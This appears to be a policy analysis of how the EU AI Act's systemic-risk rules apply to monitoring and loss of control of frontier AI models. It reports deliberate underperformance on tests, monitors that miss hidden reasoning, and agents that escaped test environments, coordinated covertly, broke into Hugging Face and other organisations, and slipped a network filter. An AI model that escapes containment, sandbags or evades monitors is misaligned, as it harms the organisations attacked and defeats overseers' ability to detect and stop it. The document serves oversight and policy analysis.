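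The recruiter also needs a way to find problems the monitor misses, such as reviewing a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Otherwise she may take the absence of a flag as proof that a case has no problems.

Downstream providers have difficulty using many of these methods, which need access that only the laboratory has. A software company that uses a model over the internet cannot inspect the model's internal activity and may see only a summary of its reasoning. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra, even the summaries were missing for up to 80% of some long tasks. A company that wants to base oversight on a model's reasoning would therefore need to secure access to that reasoning in its written agreement with the laboratory.

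### Whether monitoring meets the duty to mitigate

The Code of Practice is more permissive. It lists monitoring as an example of a safety mitigation and does not expressly require a person to take part, so automated monitoring can count towards a signatory's duty to mitigate loss of control. Whether it is enough depends on the risk and on how well it works against a model that tries to evade it.

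The evidence from Astra suggests that a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions is a strong mitigation for conspicuous sabotage, provided that someone responds to its alerts. Reading the chain of thought alone would be a weak basis for accepting the risk of such a capable model. Deliberate underperformance is the most serious gap because the Code's risk tiers depend on capability tests, and a laboratory that cannot detect it cannot be sure which tier a model belongs in. Astra underperformed deliberately only when testers told it to, so the finding does not show that the model tends to do so without instruction.

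OpenAI regards the model's own alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend, as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card does not quantify that limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, according to Fortune. The AI Office can ask a signatory for its own limit before such a standard exists, because a Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

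## How developers oversee their models and how the Commission checks them

The Code of Practice lets each signatory set its own risk tiers, so a company's framework largely determines when the risk of losing control of a model leads to closer oversight. Meta, however, had not signed the Code by 30 July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) and does not appear to have signed since. Article 55 still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

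### What the companies' thresholds measure

The published frameworks measure different things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 edition, had no threshold for loss of control as such. The nearest of its three tracked risks was AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it helped each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and the "Critical" level if it could fully automate AI research. A High model needed safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development too. The abilities closest to the Code's definition of loss of control, such as undermining safeguards and self-replication, were in a separate group for further research. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

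The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closer to the Code. It included two exploratory levels for a model's ability to understand its own situation and act without detection. At the first level, Google could not rule out that a model without added safeguards would significantly undermine human control, and it proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the second, such monitoring would no longer be enough, and Google said the remedy still needed research. The monitoring proposed for the first level would be less effective on a model that can reason at length without writing anything down, as GPT-6 Astra apparently can.

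xAI chose a single number. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 accepted a model for release if it lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models state what they believe when under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The benchmark also does not measure whether anyone could stop the model.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 around risk reports and a roadmap of safety work. According to Semafor, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with no exception for close competition. Anthropic's commitment under the Code therefore appears stricter than its own policy on this point.

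The same model could therefore rank high at one company and low at another. A model that hides its actions well but does mediocre research might reach Google's first level and stay below OpenAI's High. None of these thresholds depends on how quickly the company would notice a problem and stop the model, and that was the weak point in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment, agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed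 mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's slow detection would have delayed any report to the AI Office, because the Code's deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of its model's role.

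Reading these agents' 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would have taken one person about 583 hours, so nobody could have supervised the agents that way. But an alarm for any connection from the test environment to the outside world would have needed only a person who received it and could shut the test down.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents involved two named Claude models and an internal one, and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest problem at least three months after it occurred.

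The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, Irregular, which ran tests for Anthropic, had set up the environment wrongly, so the model had real internet access when it was supposed to be working in a simulation. Anthropic described the techniques as fairly simple and the affected services as poorly protected. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

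In this case, the people responsible for the tests were wrong about what the model could access. Similarly, a recruiter who believes a tool only drafts rejections will not look for messages it has already sent. Monitoring the model's behaviour might have revealed the error, but checking the network connection before the test would have been a more direct safeguard.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, also referred to loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

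### What the companies paused and what they added

In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. For two weeks, it also paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

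OpenAI had to stop again in September after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

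The pauses show that people at both companies could still stop their models. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but too little epistemic access, because they learned of the problems too late. The September incident also suggests that the controls OpenAI strengthened in August were not enough, although this time OpenAI stopped the affected run itself.

Anthropic promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, which would add to OpenAI's automated monitoring of Astra. Evaluators with continuous access could notice a badly configured test, which someone who receives only a finished model cannot. Their independence will depend on who selects them and whether they may report to the AI Office without the company's permission.

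### The Commission's four powers

The companies decided on all these pauses themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel a provider to act, using powers that become more intrusive at each step.

| Article | When the Commission can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | To check whether a provider meets its duties | Requests for documents and information |
| 92 | When that information is insufficient, or after an alert from the Scientific Panel about systemic risk | Evaluation of the model, with access to it and, if necessary, its source code |
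| 93 | Where necessary and appropriate | Requests to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | When a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the AI Office wants to know whether a provider would notice an agent leaving the agent's test environment, it can use Article 91 to request the monitoring records and ask which roles receive alerts. Mondaq explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are vague, the Office can have independent experts test the model under Article 92. Christoph notes that before such testing, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

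At the third step, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documents and the EU representative, but the clause that allows this does not mention Article 55. The Commission may ask for measures to mitigate systemic risk only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the 2026 amendment did not change the reference to Articles 53 and 54.

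On a literal reading of the Act, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can order the provider to improve its monitoring, even if the provider's answers already reveal a weakness. The text sets no such condition on the separate power to restrict or withdraw a model, but withdrawing a model because nobody watches an alarm would be drastic. Negotiation is easier. If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider could commit, for instance, to having someone on duty whenever agents with network access are running.

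The Commission can impose a fine without an evaluation, because Article 101 covers any breach of the relevant rules, including Article 55. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model. But ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also applies the 3% cap to failures to answer. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% cap is higher than the alternative limit of €15 million. Christoph puts the 3% cap for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

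### The laboratory's own products

The AI Office has further powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a laboratory's own chatbot. Under Article 75a, it can inspect the provider's premises and interview people. Mondaq describes these powers only for systems. Apparently, then, the Office could send inspectors to ask who monitors a laboratory's coding agent, but would have to rely on Articles 91 and 92 for the underlying model.

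Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office called each of these requests a "Simple request for information". That name could cause confusion. Under the rules for AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. But Article 101 lets the Commission fine a model provider for not answering.

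The Office also depends on others to report problems it cannot see itself. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for downstream providers. A software company could use the channel to complain that a laboratory had hidden a known fault. An incident inside a laboratory may have no outside witnesses, so if the company does not report it, the Office may be able to learn of it only from an employee.

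### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission appoints them for renewable 24-month terms. Members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped write the Code's safety chapter.

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, because it can lead to an evaluation under Article 92 without the Office first waiting for correspondence with the developer to prove inadequate. This could matter if outside researchers find that a model evades its monitors and the panel understands the result before officials do.

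The scientific panel's known work on the summer's incidents has been more modest. On 9 October, it held a special meeting on loss of control, models that are hard to monitor, and AI that improves itself. It then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### The first requests, August to October

Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and has seen the process first-hand. He describes the Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

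The Commission sent two sets of requests for information. One concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, Virkkunen told journalists in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, while Virkkunen said about 20. Her figures fit better with cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, which gives a total of just over 30 for both sets.

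The safety requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office also sent the companies guidance on conducting external evaluations. This goes further than collecting documents, because a company that departs from the guidance will probably have to explain why.

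In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as the first enforcement test for the rules. According to Constantin's summary of the article, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

Virkkunen described the Commission's aim in broader terms than the law does. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said in Dublin on 14 October, in a speech that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes at second hand. Her statement suggests that the Commission would resist an argument that software alone can keep a model under control, though she was not interpreting Article 55.

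### Questions about the incidents, November to December

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on Friday 6 November, according to Virkkunen's remarks in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

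Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as they must, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If so, a stricter reporting duty would not help much by itself, because companies cannot report incidents they have not detected.

The questions also came late, more than three months after both companies disclosed the incidents, and evidence such as activity logs can disappear in that time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached the companies in October, which would shorten the gap by only a few weeks. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

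In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a model evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine over these incidents.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

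OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the incidents happened during testing, which the Act partly exempts. Constantin reports that lawyers consider such tests outside the Act's scope. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

This position is awkward for two reasons. First, the official gave Hugging Face as an example of an effect on the EU market, but in November the Commission was still asking the companies whether the EU had been affected. Second, if the duties began only when a model escaped, the Act would not require precautions to prevent an escape, such as monitoring the model.

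Bloomberg's sources describe a better argument, which is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument fits Article 55, which refers to development, and is strongest if the model was already on sale when the test took place. If the model had never been released, the companies have a serious defence, and a court may have to decide.

### Early enforcement or dialogue

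The dispute over how the Commission should use these powers began before it had them. In July, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the office to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, expected the first three to six months to influence how the powers would be used for years.

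The best reason for the Commission to act early is that the Code's standard for each company depends partly on what its peers accept. Christoph argues that prompt requests to all signatories would expose gaps before they become normal practice. If every laboratory takes a week to recognise its own agents in an attack, none of them looks unusually slow. If the Commission decided that a week is too long, it would change the standard for all of them.

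Christoph also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The comparison is limited because the Commission's platform team had more staff and years of experience from competition law, and because it is easier to judge whether a platform explained its advertising than whether a monitor would catch sabotage.

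Those who prefer dialogue can cite Virkkunen's own statement that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that good evaluation takes expertise and time. The tests of Astra showed that a monitor can catch one kind of misconduct and miss another. If the Commission set a required detection rate now, providers might tune their monitors to the official test and neglect whatever it left out. Providers may also speak more openly about failures when they do not expect a fine.

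The AI Office's small staff is also a reason to rely on dialogue, or at least to pursue only a few cases. A Commission official told Soares that the Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Touzet concludes instead that the shortage is a reason for the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. American pressure is another obstacle to enforcement, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms.

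An open letter that Uuk summarises sees a problem with dialogue because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results, and on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or withdrawal. Events in the summer support the first demand, since before July OpenAI could have declared in good faith that its test agents were isolated.

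The case for enforcement is stronger on questions of fact, such as whether a test environment has a working internet connection, who receives an alarm at night, and how many hours pass before someone stops a run. An inspector can check these without a mature science of monitoring, and a company that fails on them can hardly blame immature methods. The Commission could set firm expectations on these points and treat a breach as a reason for a fine.

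Nobody yet knows how often a monitor can catch a model that hides its intentions, so a structured dialogue is a suitable way to set the required rate, provided that it produces something the Office can enforce. A laboratory could propose a minimum detection rate, agree to have outsiders test the rate after each major change to the model, and accept that it must restrict the model's tools if the rate falls below the minimum. Once the Commission had made the commitment binding, the laboratory could not lower the minimum on its own shortly before a release.
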